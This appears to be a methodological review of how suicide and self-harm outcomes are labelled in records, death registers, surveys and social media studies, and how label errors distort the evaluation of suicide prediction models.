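Neither study could detect self-harm that the patient had never mentioned to a clinician. To find such cases, researchers have to ask people about self-harm and then check their records. Mars and colleagues did this with participants in the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC), which has followed children born around Bristol in the early 1990s.

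Of the participants who agreed to let researchers use their health records, 2,363 had answered a questionnaire on self-harm at 16. On it, 419 (17.7%) said they had hurt themselves on purpose, with or without suicidal intent, but only 12 of them had a matching hospital record. Hospitals had recorded 15 attendances for self-harm before the questionnaire, and participants had not reported three of them.

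Almost all of the disagreement therefore comes from self-reports with no matching hospital record, which number in the hundreds. Only three hospital records have no matching self-report, and even those may not all be errors, because Mars and colleagues also counted some codes for accidents, which hospitals often use for self-harm. Missing data also explain some of the gap. Emergency department data were incomplete and available only from 2007, and two thirds of the people admitted for self-harm had no emergency record of it.

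The imbalance is smaller among people already in treatment. In a Danish study that Mars and colleagues list, researchers interviewed 243 people a year after they were admitted to hospital for a suicide attempt. The participants did not mention seven attempts that were in hospital records, and they reported nine that were not.

Linked records also cover people who don't answer questionnaires. In the ALSPAC sample, 4.8% of those who had not completed the self-harm questionnaire had been in hospital for a mental health problem, compared with 2.1% of those who completed it. The rate of admission for self-harm was higher among non-completers too (2.0% against 1.2%), though that difference could be due to chance.

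But linkage has its own gaps, because many people never respond to a request for consent. When Mummé and colleagues linked the same cohort to the Bristol register, they found 160 people with at least one episode, of whom only 43 had given full consent. The other 117 were in the data only because a British legal provision allows some research without individual consent. Without it, the study would have missed 53 of the 59 men.

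### Unequal contact with care

Labels from medical records measure contact with care as well as suicidal behaviour. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 people, and 100 people in each group attempt suicide in a year. Of these, 60 in the first group and 30 in the second go to hospital. Even if hospitals code every case correctly, a model trained on the records will estimate the second group's risk at half the first's. Testing will not expose the mistake, because the test labels also leave out people who did not go to hospital. A model that correctly gave both groups the same risk would appear to overestimate the second group's risk.

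A model's inputs can compound the bias in its labels. Walsh et al. found that past hospital use was among the most important inputs for predicting attempts far in advance. Frequent visits can be a sign of serious illness, but they also create more opportunities for a patient to be labeled as having attempted suicide.

A few patients with many episodes can also dominate data that count episodes rather than people. In the Bristol data, 36 of the 160 people accounted for 313 of the 437 episodes, so a model trained on those episodes would mainly reflect those 36 people.

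Differences in documentation can have a similar effect among people who do receive care. In Walsh et al.'s data, the experts confirmed an attempt for 64% of White patients with a self-injury code and 52% of Black patients with one. Perhaps Black patients more often had accidents or harmed themselves without suicidal intent. Clinicians may also have asked them about intent less often or recorded less, in which case the experts would have put real attempts in the control group. The model used race as an input, so it could learn the difference whatever the cause.

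The veterans' data have the same problem with age. Veterans aged 60 or over at enrolment made up 24% of those without a code but only 3% of those with one. Self-harm may have been rarer among them, or clinicians may have recognised it less often. If missing codes led a model to predict low risk for older men, that would be particularly worrying, because suicide rates have traditionally been highest in old age.

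### Changes in coding systems

A change in coding system can also change the labels, even if patients' behaviour stays the same. Under ICD-9-CM, the American system in use until 2015, coders had to add a second code to record whether an injury was deliberate, and how often they did so varied widely between health systems. ICD-10-CM includes intent in the main code for many injuries. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care*, a plan for a prediction model that uses both systems, classes certain injuries recorded under ICD-9-CM without a second code as "possibly related to self-harm", which reflects the uncertainty about intent better than calling them accidents.

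After the change, coders recorded fewer injuries as undetermined and more as self-harm. The meaning of "undetermined" also seems to have changed. In earlier work by Simon's group, notes showed clear self-harm in about 80% of undetermined injuries among people with recent mental health treatment. In the 2020 study, notes showed it in 9 of 46 undetermined injuries. The two samples differ, but Simon and colleagues conclude that comparing self-harm rates across the change would be "seriously flawed".

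The share of injuries coded as accidents also rose. It increased by about three percentage points in Kentucky hospitals in the first month of ICD-10-CM coding, according to *Interrupted time series design*, and by about one point among young adults in 12 states, according to *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends*. These shifts are small compared with all injuries but could be large compared with self-harm. A model trained on records from before October 2015 and tested on later ones might appear to get better or worse only because the labels had changed.

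### Attempts recovered from clinical notes

Clinical notes often contain details that the codes leave out. When Mummé and colleagues read the free text in the Bristol register, the number of people identified with one type of injury rose from 17 to 32. But Kumar and colleagues' reviewers needed 25 minutes to two hours per chart, whereas their model processed the data for all 1.3 million veterans in about 63 hours. Researchers have therefore built software to process the notes.

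Bunnell, Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes*, trained neural networks on notes from a Florida hospital system. The networks detected self-harm codes with an AUC of 0.99 from notes written within 24 hours of the code, and predicted a patient's first self-harm code with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.82 from notes written one to six months earlier. An earlier study using the same approach at another institution reached 0.88.

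The detection result probably overstates how well the networks recognise self-harm. Patients with a code had about six times as many notes as the controls. Their notes came most often from the emergency department, while the controls' notes mostly recorded routine progress. A network could do well by distinguishing an emergency from an ordinary appointment. A fairer test would use other emergency patients as controls.

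The labels also contained errors. Reviewers read the notes of 200 patients with a self-harm code and 200 without one. They found no self-harm in 39 of the coded patients, and found self-harm in two of the uncoded patients. Bunnell and colleagues calculate a sensitivity of 99% from these results, but that figure applies only to a sample in which half of the patients have a code. In a hospital with 2,000 coded and 100,000 uncoded patients, the same error rates would mean 1,610 correctly coded cases and 1,000 missed ones, a sensitivity of 62%. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the sample included only two missed cases.

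Simpler tools, such as the *Self Harm v1* definition, search for phrases. It combines diagnosis codes with words from the patient's stated reason for the visit, and excludes phrases in which the patient denies self-harm. An early version flagged people who had hurt themselves by accident while cooking. After a revision, reviewers in three states judged 88% to 97% of the flagged visits to be valid. But they accepted any visit with a self-harm code, even if no text supported the code, so they could not have caught wrong codes like those Bunnell and colleagues found.

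Large language models can take more of the context into account, and clinicians already use them to help review charts. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a 2026 tutorial, warns that careful clinical validation has not kept up with this use. Mental health notes often express risk indirectly or by negation, so a model has to distinguish a patient's attempt last night from one ten years ago, one by a relative, or one the patient denies. Models that read notes more accurately could correct many of the errors that coders introduce, but they can't recover an attempt the patient never disclosed or the clinician never wrote down.

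### Confirming a reported attempt

If a survey participant reports a recent attempt and a hospital treated them for self-harm that week, the hospital record is strong evidence of the incident and its date. The clinical notes may also establish that the participant wanted to die, which the diagnostic code usually can't.

A missing record is much weaker evidence. The person may have stayed at home, gone to a hospital outside the dataset or told the staff it was an accident. If Mars and colleagues had treated every report without a hospital record as false, they would have relabelled 407 of their 419 cases as non-cases. A missing record means more if the participant says they received treatment, but it still isn't conclusive. Mars and colleagues cite an American study of patients in treatment, in which researchers found a medical record for only 82% of the episodes that participants said had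 been treated.

Researchers should label people with no recorded suicide attempt as unknown unless they have other evidence. Shakya and Lambert point out that even a death by suicide may be missing from the medical record, because it may involve only a coroner and not a hospital.

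## Deaths by suicide in official registers

Death registers include people who never answered a questionnaire or went to hospital. But to record a death as suicide, an official has to judge what the person intended without being able to ask them.

### How officials certify a suicide

In the United States, a medical examiner or coroner investigates deaths that may not be natural. Medical examiners are usually doctors, while many coroners are elected and need no medical training. Both record the manner of death as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. To record a death as suicide, they need evidence that the person's own act caused it and that the person meant to die.

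Intent is usually harder to establish than the cause of death. A note, an earlier attempt or a remark to a friend can be evidence of it, but many people leave no such evidence, and relatives who fear stigma may not disclose what they know. The official certifying the death may then record an accident, or choose "undetermined" because the evidence fits more than one explanation.

Whether a death is recorded as suicide also depends on the required standard of proof. Coroners in England and Wales needed proof beyond reasonable doubt until 2018, when the High Court ruled that suicide only had to be more likely than not. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 2020. The same evidence could therefore have led to different conclusions in 2017 and 2019. The United States has no single national standard.

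Countries also count suicides differently. Official British figures include deaths of undetermined intent among people aged 15 and over, whereas American figures include only deaths certified as suicide.

### Estimates of missed suicides

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018) cites research suggesting that medical examiners almost never wrongly certify a death as suicide but may miss up to a quarter of suicides. If they missed a quarter in 2024, when 48,824 suicides were recorded, the actual number was about 65,000. Simon and colleagues counted deaths of undetermined intent as probable suicides, which added 5% to 10% to the count, but this still misses suicides recorded as accidents.

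Suicides that officials miss at random have little effect on a model's measured AUC, but they make its estimates of risk too low. Suppose 20 of 100,000 people die by suicide and officials recognise 15. The other five are a negligible share of the 99,985 people labelled negative, but the model would underestimate risk by a quarter.

Omissions that depend on a person's medical history are a bigger problem, because officials may treat psychiatric treatment as evidence of intent and many models use it as an input. Suppose that 60 of 100 people who died by suicide had been in treatment, and that officials classified 54 of those 60 deaths as suicides but only 24 of the other 40. A model that flagged everyone in treatment would have a true sensitivity of 60% but a measured sensitivity of 69% (54 of the 78 recorded suicides).

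Misclassification also seems to vary between groups. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* analyses 105,946 American deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials recorded as suicide or as injury of undetermined intent. The odds of a death being recorded as undetermined rather than as suicide were 2.38 times as high for Black people as for White people, and 1.17 times as high for Hispanic people. The odds for people aged 55 and over were about half those for people aged 15 to 34.

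These ratios don't measure misclassification directly, because some undetermined deaths are accidents. If two groups have equally many ambiguous accidents but one has half as many suicides, that group's odds of an undetermined verdict will be twice as high even if officials never miss a suicide. Black Americans' recorded suicide rate was less than half that of White Americans, so this could explain much of the Black–White ratio of 2.38. But the Hispanic rate was also less than half the White rate, and the Hispanic ratio was only 1.17. The Black–White difference therefore can't be dismissed as an artefact, though its size is uncertain.

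A low suicide rate does not automatically produce a high ratio, and some of the difference is probably due to suicides that officials failed to recognise.

Researchers have tried to reclassify undetermined deaths with software. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a study of investigators' written accounts of suicides, homicides and undetermined deaths in 37 states. Models identified suicides among Black people better when they used accounts specific to that group. But because such models learn from deaths that officials have already certified, they may miss the same kinds of suicides that officials miss.

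### Matching participants to the National Death Index

American researchers can use the National Death Index, which holds more than 115 million death records from 1979 onwards, to find out whether participants have died. According to CDC's *National Death Index*, researchers may use it only for statistical purposes in health studies. An independent board must approve each project.

Researchers submit identifying details for each participant, and the index returns possible matches with the date and state of death and the certificate number. Researchers pay extra for the cause of death. CDC's *NDI Searches* warns that a record with only the minimum details can produce many possible matches. CDC's *Apply to Use NDI* explains that researchers then have to decide which match, if any, is correct.

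Searches of death registers can miss a participant's death or match the participant to someone else's. If a participant changed their surname or mistyped their date of birth, the search may miss their death, and the study will count them as alive. It will usually also miss people who died abroad. A false match is less likely to create a false suicide, because only 1.6% of American deaths are recorded as suicides, although the share is higher among young people. Missed matches are therefore probably the greater problem for suicide research, especially when participants gave false names.

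Results usually arrive within two weeks, but the final file for a calendar year isn't available until at least 12 months after the year ends. A death in January 2026 therefore won't be in a final file until the end of 2027 or later. An early version can appear within weeks of the year's end. Ahmad and colleagues note that some deaths take longer to investigate and that reports of injury deaths tend to arrive late, so this version is less reliable for suicide than for most causes.

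### The arithmetic of rarity

The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives an official rate of 14.4 suicides per 100,000 people in 2024. KFF reports a slightly lower rate of 13.7, which is adjusted to a standard mix of ages. The unadjusted rate of 14.4 is the right one for estimating how many deaths to expect.

At a rounded rate of 15 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a study of 1,000 people would have an 86% chance of recording none in a year. Observing 100 deaths would take about 667,000 person-years, such as 66,700 people followed for ten years. The table compares this with two groups of patients, using yearly rates from Spittal and colleagues.

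| Group | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths among 1,000 people in a year | Person-years needed for 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| General US population | 15 | 0.15 | 667,000 |
| People discharged from psychiatric hospital | 500 | 5 | 20,000 |
| People discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2,000 | 20 | 5,000 |

Even 100 deaths give only a rough estimate of a model's sensitivity. If the model flagged 50 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. If it flagged five out of ten, the range would be about 19% to 81%.

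The expected number of deaths also depends on the sample's sex ratio. In 2024, the suicide rate was 23.2 per 100,000 for men and 5.7 for women. At those rates, the 841 people in Badian and colleagues' image study, 83% of them women, would produce about one death every 14 years. Deaths may be more frequent in this sample because many participants reported suicidal thoughts, but no plausible adjustment would make it large enough on its own. Pooling several online cohorts would help.

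*News You Can Use National Death Index*, from the US National Institutes of Health, gives an example price of about $1,850 to search for 1,000 patients over ten years. If the price rose in proportion, searching for the 66,700 people needed to find 100 suicides in the general population would cost about $123,000, which is small compared with the cost of recruiting them.

### Deaths after outpatient visits

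Simon and colleagues avoided having to recruit participants by using the records of seven health systems. Their models estimated the chance of suicide in the 90 days after a visit, using up to 313 predictors, including diagnoses, medication, earlier suicide attempts and answers to a depression questionnaire. The researchers chose a form of regression that drops weak predictors, trained the models on 65% of visits and tested them on the rest.

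The model predicted suicide deaths with an AUC of 0.861 for visits to mental health specialists and 0.833 for primary care visits by people with a mental health diagnosis. The table shows outcomes after specialist visits at different thresholds.

| Visits flagged | Share of suicides that followed a flagged visit | Share of flagged visits followed by suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 23.1% | 0.62% |
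| Top 5% | 48.1% | 0.26% |
| Top 10% | 64.3% | 0.17% |
| Top 25% | 80.4% | 0.08% |

Almost half of the deaths followed the 5% of visits with the highest scores, and the model's predicted risks were close to the observed ones. But only about 1 in 385 flagged visits was followed by a suicide within 90 days.

The researchers divided the data by visit rather than by patient, so someone who died after several visits could appear in both the training and the test data. This may have made the test slightly easier, but the effect was probably small because a regression of this kind is less prone to memorising individuals than many other models.

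The model also can't flag people who never make such a visit. Simon and colleagues cite research in which only half of those who died by suicide had received any mental health diagnosis or treatment in the previous year. Flagging the top 5% of visits would therefore reach at most about a quarter of the people who die by suicide.

Better algorithms may not make predictions of suicide much better. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* reports that more complex models with detailed timing information did not improve predictions from health records.

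### Why a high AUC coexists with a low predictive value

At the rates Simon and colleagues observed, about 27 of every 100,000 specialist visits would be followed by a suicide within 90 days. The 5,000 flagged visits would include 13 of those 27, and the other 4,987 would be false alarms.

The AUC does not reflect this imbalance because it compares one case with one non-case at a time. An AUC of 0.861 means that, on average, a visit followed by suicide scores higher than 86.1% of visits not followed by suicide. The remaining 13.9%, nearly 13,900 visits, score higher than the visit followed by suicide.

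A flag multiplies the odds of suicide by the positive likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here the ratio is 48% divided by 5%, or about 9.6, so a flag raises the risk from 27 to about 260 in 100,000. This is a large relative increase, but the risk is still small. For half of the flagged visits to be followed by suicide at the same sensitivity, the model could wrongly flag only 13 of the 99,973 visits in every 100,000 that are not followed by suicide, a specificity of 99.99%.

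The same study's model of suicide attempts had an almost identical AUC of 0.851, but 5.4% of its top-scoring visits were followed by an attempt, about 20 times the figure for deaths. The difference is mostly because recorded attempts were far more common than deaths.

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Using Electronic Health Records*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, quotes Simon as saying that the tools are accurate enough to help clinicians identify people at high risk and contact those who miss appointments. That claim is reasonable for such modest interventions. The paper recommends a further assessment when the predicted risk of an attempt exceeds 5% and a safety plan when it exceeds 10%, but does not propose hospitalising everyone with a high score.

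### The 2025 meta-analysis

Spittal and colleagues' review, published in *PLOS Medicine* in September 2025, pooled 12 estimates for deaths by suicide from cohort studies. The pooled AUC was 0.69, specificity was 95% and sensitivity was 45%, meaning the models missed more than half of the deaths.

That result depends partly on the threshold. Where a study reported several, the reviewers used the one that flagged the top 5%. At that threshold, Simon and colleagues' model also missed just over half of the deaths. It would have caught 80% of the deaths if it had flagged a quarter of visits, but with many more false alarms.

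The pooled AUC may also be too low. Even a model that only divided people into two groups, with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, would have an AUC of 0.70. A model that also ranked people within those groups should usually do better.

Scimex's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025), a press release about the review, states that only 6% of people classed as high risk died by suicide. This figure was calculated from the pooled accuracy and an assumed yearly suicide rate of 0.7%, about 47 times the rate in the general population. It is too high for most screening programmes. The predictive value was 0.3% in five of the cohort studies listed in the review, and 14% in an Iranian study of people who had already attempted suicide.

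*Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk* covers 4,810 American veterans who died by suicide, of whom 452 (9%) had been in the high-risk group. That percentage can mislead unless the size of the group is known. If the group contained one patient in 1,000, 9% of the deaths would be about 90 times its proportional share. The low-risk patients also had more missing data, so some may have had low scores because the health system had little information about them.

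### Unequal performance across racial and ethnic groups

A model can perform well on average but poorly in small groups. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) describes a study in which Coley and colleagues examined nearly 14 million mental health visits by 1.4 million patients. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on half of the patients and tested both on the other half.

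| Patients' race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide, whole dataset | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

The gap was wider when the researchers flagged the top 10% of visits, with the logistic regression identifying 62% of the visits followed by suicide among White patients but only 10% among Black patients. The model ranked Black patients fairly well against one another (AUC 0.775), but the recorded suicide rate after their visits was about a fifth of the rate for White patients, so it probably scored most of them below the shared threshold.

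The estimates for the smallest groups are very uncertain. The 768 people who died made 3,143 visits in the 90 days before their deaths, or about four each. At that average, the 21 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients would represent only about five people, and only some of them were in the test data. The result for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity is less uncertain because it is based on many more deaths.

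Coley and colleagues suggest several reasons why their models predicted suicide less accurately for Black and American Indian or Alaska Native patients, including unequal access to care, biased diagnosis and suicides misclassified as accidents. Simon, a co-author, said they could not tell which was responsible. Misclassified deaths could keep tests from detecting a bias, just as missing hospital records can.

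Other models have performed more evenly across racial and ethnic groups. Medical Xpress' *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that an audit of the suicide-attempt model used by Kaiser Permanente in Washington found no racial or ethnic disparities. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* also found similar performance across these groups, with an overall AUC of 0.823. That study included 899 visits followed by suicide, so its results for small groups probably rest on few deaths too.

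More data on neglected groups would help, but slowly, because even large samples contain few suicides. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* tested existing models on the records of 16,835 patients, of whom 85% were American Indian and only 37 had died by suicide.

### Weibo posts by people who died

Social media researchers seldom have death records, so some look for deaths that are already public. Zhang, Li and Zhu (2015), in *Recognizing Temporal Linguistic Expression Pattern of Individual with Suicide Risk*, studied 30 users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, who had died by suicide. A Weibo user known for collecting news reports of such deaths gave them a list of names. They checked the list against news reports and the comments left on each account, and excluded celebrities, people who were not Chinese citizens and anyone with fewer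 than 20 posts.

They compared these users with 60 living ones, 30 with high scores and 30 with low scores on a 36-item suicide questionnaire. Software measured 102 features of each person's language, such as pronouns and punctuation, and how these features changed over time. They then used decision trees to try to sort users into the three groups.

The paper reports an accuracy above 60%, compared with 33% for guessing among three equal groups. But its two detailed results, 67% and 78%, correspond to six and seven correct classifications out of nine people, so their confidence intervals are wide (30% to 93% and 40% to 97%). With 102 features and only 30 deaths, some apparent differences in language are likely to be due to chance.

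The deaths are probably real, since news reports and mourners' comments both supported them, although the researchers did not check death certificates. Selection is a greater problem, because deaths that attract news coverage and a collector's attention are unlikely to be typical, and some may have become news because the person had written about suicide online. The living users came from a random sample of active accounts, so the model could have learned to recognise newsworthy people or different posting habits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and possible errors in the questionnaire groups.

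### Deaths as ground truth

Official death records are the best available label for a model meant to predict suicide deaths. Suicide prevention most needs to reduce deaths, and studies of attempts can't replace studies of deaths because people who attempt suicide differ in age and sex from those who die by it. A death certificate also doesn't depend on whether the person was willing to disclose their thoughts.

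Registered death by suicide is a poor label for whether someone needed help. A person at risk may survive because treatment worked, because they had no access to lethal means or because someone arrived in time. In the data, they will look the same as someone who was never at risk.

Successful prevention can make a good model look worse. Suppose staff contact the patients after the 5,000 flagged visits in the earlier example and prevent five of the 13 deaths. The model's measured sensitivity would fall from 48% to 36% (8 of 22), and its predictive value from 0.26% to 0.16%, although its predictions were just as good. Simon and colleagues warn that effective prevention programmes could weaken the link between the predictors they used and later suicidal behaviour.

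Chance also limits how accurately any model can predict suicide. Suicide risk might be distributed so that, in a population of 100,000, 1,000 people each have a 1% risk of dying by suicide within a year and the rest each have a 0.005% risk. A model that assigned everyone their exact risk would have an AUC of about 0.83, and 99% of the people in its high-risk group would not die by suicide that year. No other model could predict those deaths better from the same information.

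## Adding interviews, records and death data to an online study

Badian and colleagues called for labels like theirs to be checked against interviews, medical records and death data. Some teams have already combined people's online activity with medical records or interviews, and their experience shows that such studies can lose many participants.

### Facebook posts linked to medical records

In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues asked patients in a large urban emergency department to share their Facebook posts and medical records. They approached 11,224 people, and 2,903 agreed. Of those, 1,175 could log in to Facebook and let the researchers' app copy their posts. Among these 1,175 patients, 176 had a diagnosis code for depression, and 114 of the 176 had written at least 500 words before the code first appeared.

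The researchers compared these 114 patients with 569 who had no such code. A model that used only posts from before the first diagnosis had an AUC of 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.63 to 0.75 given sampling error. The AUC was 0.72 when the model used only the last six months of posts from people who had written enough.

The labels came from outside the questionnaire and the posts, which is an advance on most social media research, but they still have two problems. A code can record only that a patient mentioned a history of depression, as Eichstaedt and colleagues acknowledge. And the model is meant to help find people whose depression doctors have missed, but the test counts those people as healthy. The researchers reduced this second problem by dropping possible controls who had related diagnoses or took antidepressants, but this also removed some of the patients a clinic would find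 hardest to classify.

*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* extends the approach to 21 groups of conditions in 999 consenting patients. Adding Facebook language to demographic information improved predictions for 18 of the 21 groups. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* uses Facebook data from people with clinically confirmed diagnoses, and its models could identify schizophrenia spectrum and mood disorders more than a year before the first psychiatric hospital stay. Neither result concerns suicide attempts or deaths.

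### Donated tweets and reported attempts

OurDataHelps, a website run by the company Qntfy, collects social media data that people donate for mental health research. Donors report any past suicide attempts and their dates in a questionnaire. Relatives can donate the data of someone who died by suicide.

The organisers of the CLPsych 2021 competition used these donations to have teams identify people who had attempted suicide from the tweets they wrote beforehand, a harder task than the 2019 one. MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues (2021), in *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment*, started with 3,631 donors, including 1,613 who had attempted suicide, some of whom died. Only 250 of these 1,613 had donated tweets from before a dated attempt and given their age and gender. Of those, 97 had tweeted in the six months before the attempt and 68 in the last 30 days.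 The organisers matched each of them with a donor of the same gender and similar age who had reported no attempt.

| Tweets used | People in the test | Best AUC | Interval allowing for the luck of the sample | AUC of the organisers' simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 30 days | 22 | 0.74 | 0.53 to 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Last six months | 30 | 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.99 | 0.76 |

Even these intervals are optimistic, because each "best" result is the highest of 15 entries. An earlier study that used more of the donations reached 0.89 and 0.93, but it also included people who had announced a past attempt on social media.

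MacAvaney and colleagues call their labels "actual outcomes", in contrast to proxy labels. An attempt is closer to what matters than a stranger's rating of a post. But donors reported their own attempts in a questionnaire, sometimes years later, and the organisers describe no check against hospital records or death certificates. A single label also combined attempts with any deaths, so we can't tell from the competition whether the models work equally well for both.

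### Google searches and video interviews

In *Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations*, Comtois, Smythe and colleagues (2026) went online to recruit American adults with current suicidal thoughts. They collected at least a year of each person's Google searches and interviewed everyone over Zoom about past attempts. Participants then answered a short survey every two weeks for a year.

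The team wanted 1,000 participants but enrolled 485 from 15,120 sign-up records. It identified 489 other records as fraudulent, of which automatic checks caught 217 and staff found 272. More than half of the fraudulent records came from people outside the United States. ResearchMatch, a recruitment site funded by the National Institutes of Health, supplied the largest share.

At least 70% of those who enrolled completed each survey, and 81 people reported a total of 124 suicide attempts during the year. One participant died, of a cause the researchers could not determine. The number of attempts is useful for testing forecasts, but everyone in the study already had suicidal thoughts, so the study can't show how well a model would screen the public.

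The baseline interviews covered only past attempts. For attempts during the follow-up year, Comtois and colleagues relied on the question "Have you attempted to kill yourself?", followed by questions about what happened, when, and what treatment the person received. Trained coders could use those descriptions to correct some of the misunderstandings that single questions produce. At baseline, the interviews found a past attempt in 390 people and the survey in 380. The two methods could still disagree about many individuals, so a person-by-person comparison would be worth publishing and could also help with validation.

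Such studies remain rare. *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health*, a 2025 review, finds far fewer studies of individuals' searches than of search trends in whole populations. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* describes one such study, of 43 young people in hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Before admission, 27 had made searches related to suicide. A system that looked only for such searches would have missed the other 16.

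### Interviewing all the positives and some of the negatives

Researchers can measure a questionnaire's errors by interviewing only some of the people who answer it. In a two-stage design, everyone answers the questionnaire, then researchers interview all those who screened positive and a random sample of those who screened negative. *Psychiatric disorders and urbanization in Germany* uses data from a national survey that did this, interviewing half of the negatives. The Australian survey in *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity* sampled both groups, interviewing 1,825 positives and 164 negatives.

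In the invented example of 10,000 people, the questionnaire labelled 875 positive and 9,125 negative. Suppose interviewers speak to all 875 positives and 900 of the negatives, and make no mistakes.

| Questionnaire label | People | Interviewed | Cases found | People each interview represents | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 875 | 875 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Negative | 9,125 | 900 | About 10 | 10.1 | 101 |
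| Total | 10,000 | 1,775 | About 410 | | 501 |

The questionnaire found 400 of an estimated 501 cases, a sensitivity of 80%. This figure is uncertain because it depends on 10 missed cases, each representing about ten people. A count of 10 is compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 18, so the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between about 68% and 89%. Interviewing 3,000 negatives would narrow that range to roughly 75% to 85%, but would require 2,100 more interviews. The specificity is much more certain because the interviewers checked every positive.

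Without the weighting, the questionnaire would appear to have flagged 400 of the 410 cases found in the 1,775 interviews, a sensitivity of 98%, and its specificity would appear to be 65% instead of 95%. Statisticians call this verification bias. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* corrects for it with a method by Begg and Greenes, which, like the table, uses the people whom researchers checked to estimate the outcomes of those they didn't. But the correction needs enough missed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns about studies with few of them and recommends planning a large enough random sample of negatives from the start.

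*Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia* reports that two-phase studies rarely interview anyone who screened negative. In two Brazilian studies, correcting for the screening test's accuracy almost doubled the estimated prevalence of dementia.

The same interviews can test a model if it was not trained on the people interviewed. The researchers would count each interviewed negative about ten times and calculate the AUC against the interviewers' findings. The good model from the earlier example would then score about 0.80 instead of 0.63.

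A cheaper check uses only the participants who answered "yes". A model that detects real risk should usually score the 400 confirmed cases above the 475 false positives. If it scores both groups equally high, it has probably learned to predict who answers "yes". Adding more participants without interviewing them would not reveal this problem.

### Correcting the prevalence

The earlier formula for estimating true prevalence from observed prevalence is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The two-stage study doesn't need it, because the weighted interviews already give a prevalence of 5%. The correction is useful when another survey uses the same questionnaire without interviews.

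Suppose that 12% of people in a new survey screen positive. With the questionnaire's error rates from the example, the corrected prevalence is 9.3%. If the new sample contains more careless respondents, so that the specificity is 0.90 instead of 0.95, the corrected prevalence is 2.9%. Error rates measured among hospital patients or carefully screened volunteers may therefore be badly wrong for a crowdsourced sample.

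The formula can also give impossible answers. If only 3% screened positive, for example, it would put the true prevalence at −2.7%. Bristol Vaccine Centre notes this problem in its guide to the method, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula is undefined when cases and non-cases are equally likely to test positive. Published confidence intervals can also be too narrow. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, most of the standard ones treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly.

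Even a perfect correction repairs only the rate. It can't tell a model which 475 of the 875 positive labels are false.

### When the interview is wrong too

Interviewers make mistakes, and even small error rates matter a great deal among the negatives. Suppose they recognise 85% of true cases and wrongly identify 2% of everyone else as cases. Among the 900 negatives, they would find about 8 real cases that the questionnaire missed and 18 false ones. Each of the 26 would again represent about ten people, and the questionnaire's estimated sensitivity would fall to 57%, although the questionnaire itself had not changed.

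Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If 60 of the 100 people who concealed their suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire also concealed them from the interviewer, the interviewers would find about four missed cases instead of ten, and the questionnaire would appear to have a sensitivity of 91%. This error is more worrying because the questionnaire and interviews agree, so the researchers have no reason to suspect either.

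*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers methods for use when no test is a gold standard. These methods can help when the tests' errors are independent, but no statistical method can detect concealment that leaves no trace in the data. Researchers can have a second interviewer rate recordings of some interviews, which would reveal inconsistent judgement. They should also hold the interview within a few days of the questionnaire and ask about the same period, or a real change in someone's thoughts will look like an error.

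### Anonymity or identity

Anonymous participants may disclose more and face less risk if data leak, but researchers cannot interview them later, find their records or send help. A sensible compromise is to store identifying details separately from the research data, as Comtois and colleagues did. They also tightly restricted access to the file that connects the two and obtained a federal certificate that protects participants' identities.

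Participants still have to believe these promises. Researchers could measure how being identifiable affects answers by asking a randomly chosen half of participants for contact details before the questionnaire and letting the other half answer anonymously. If the first group reported far fewer suicidal thoughts, the researchers would know that identification had changed the answers, but not which group had answered more truthfully.

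### Consent to linkage

Estimates of how many people would allow linkage vary widely. *Willingness of population health survey participants to provide personal health information* (Jaswal, Ialomiteanu and colleagues, 2024) describes a telephone survey in Ontario that put different requests to randomly chosen groups. Of the people asked for permission to match them by surname, birth year and postal code, 82% agreed, while only 17% of those asked for a health insurance number gave it.

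The 82% probably makes the first method look better than it is. The first request described sharing survey answers with a health research organisation but did not clearly mention medical records, while the second explicitly stated that researchers would link the answers to health information. Some people may also not have had their card with them. A suicide study should use the clearer wording, even if fewer people agree.

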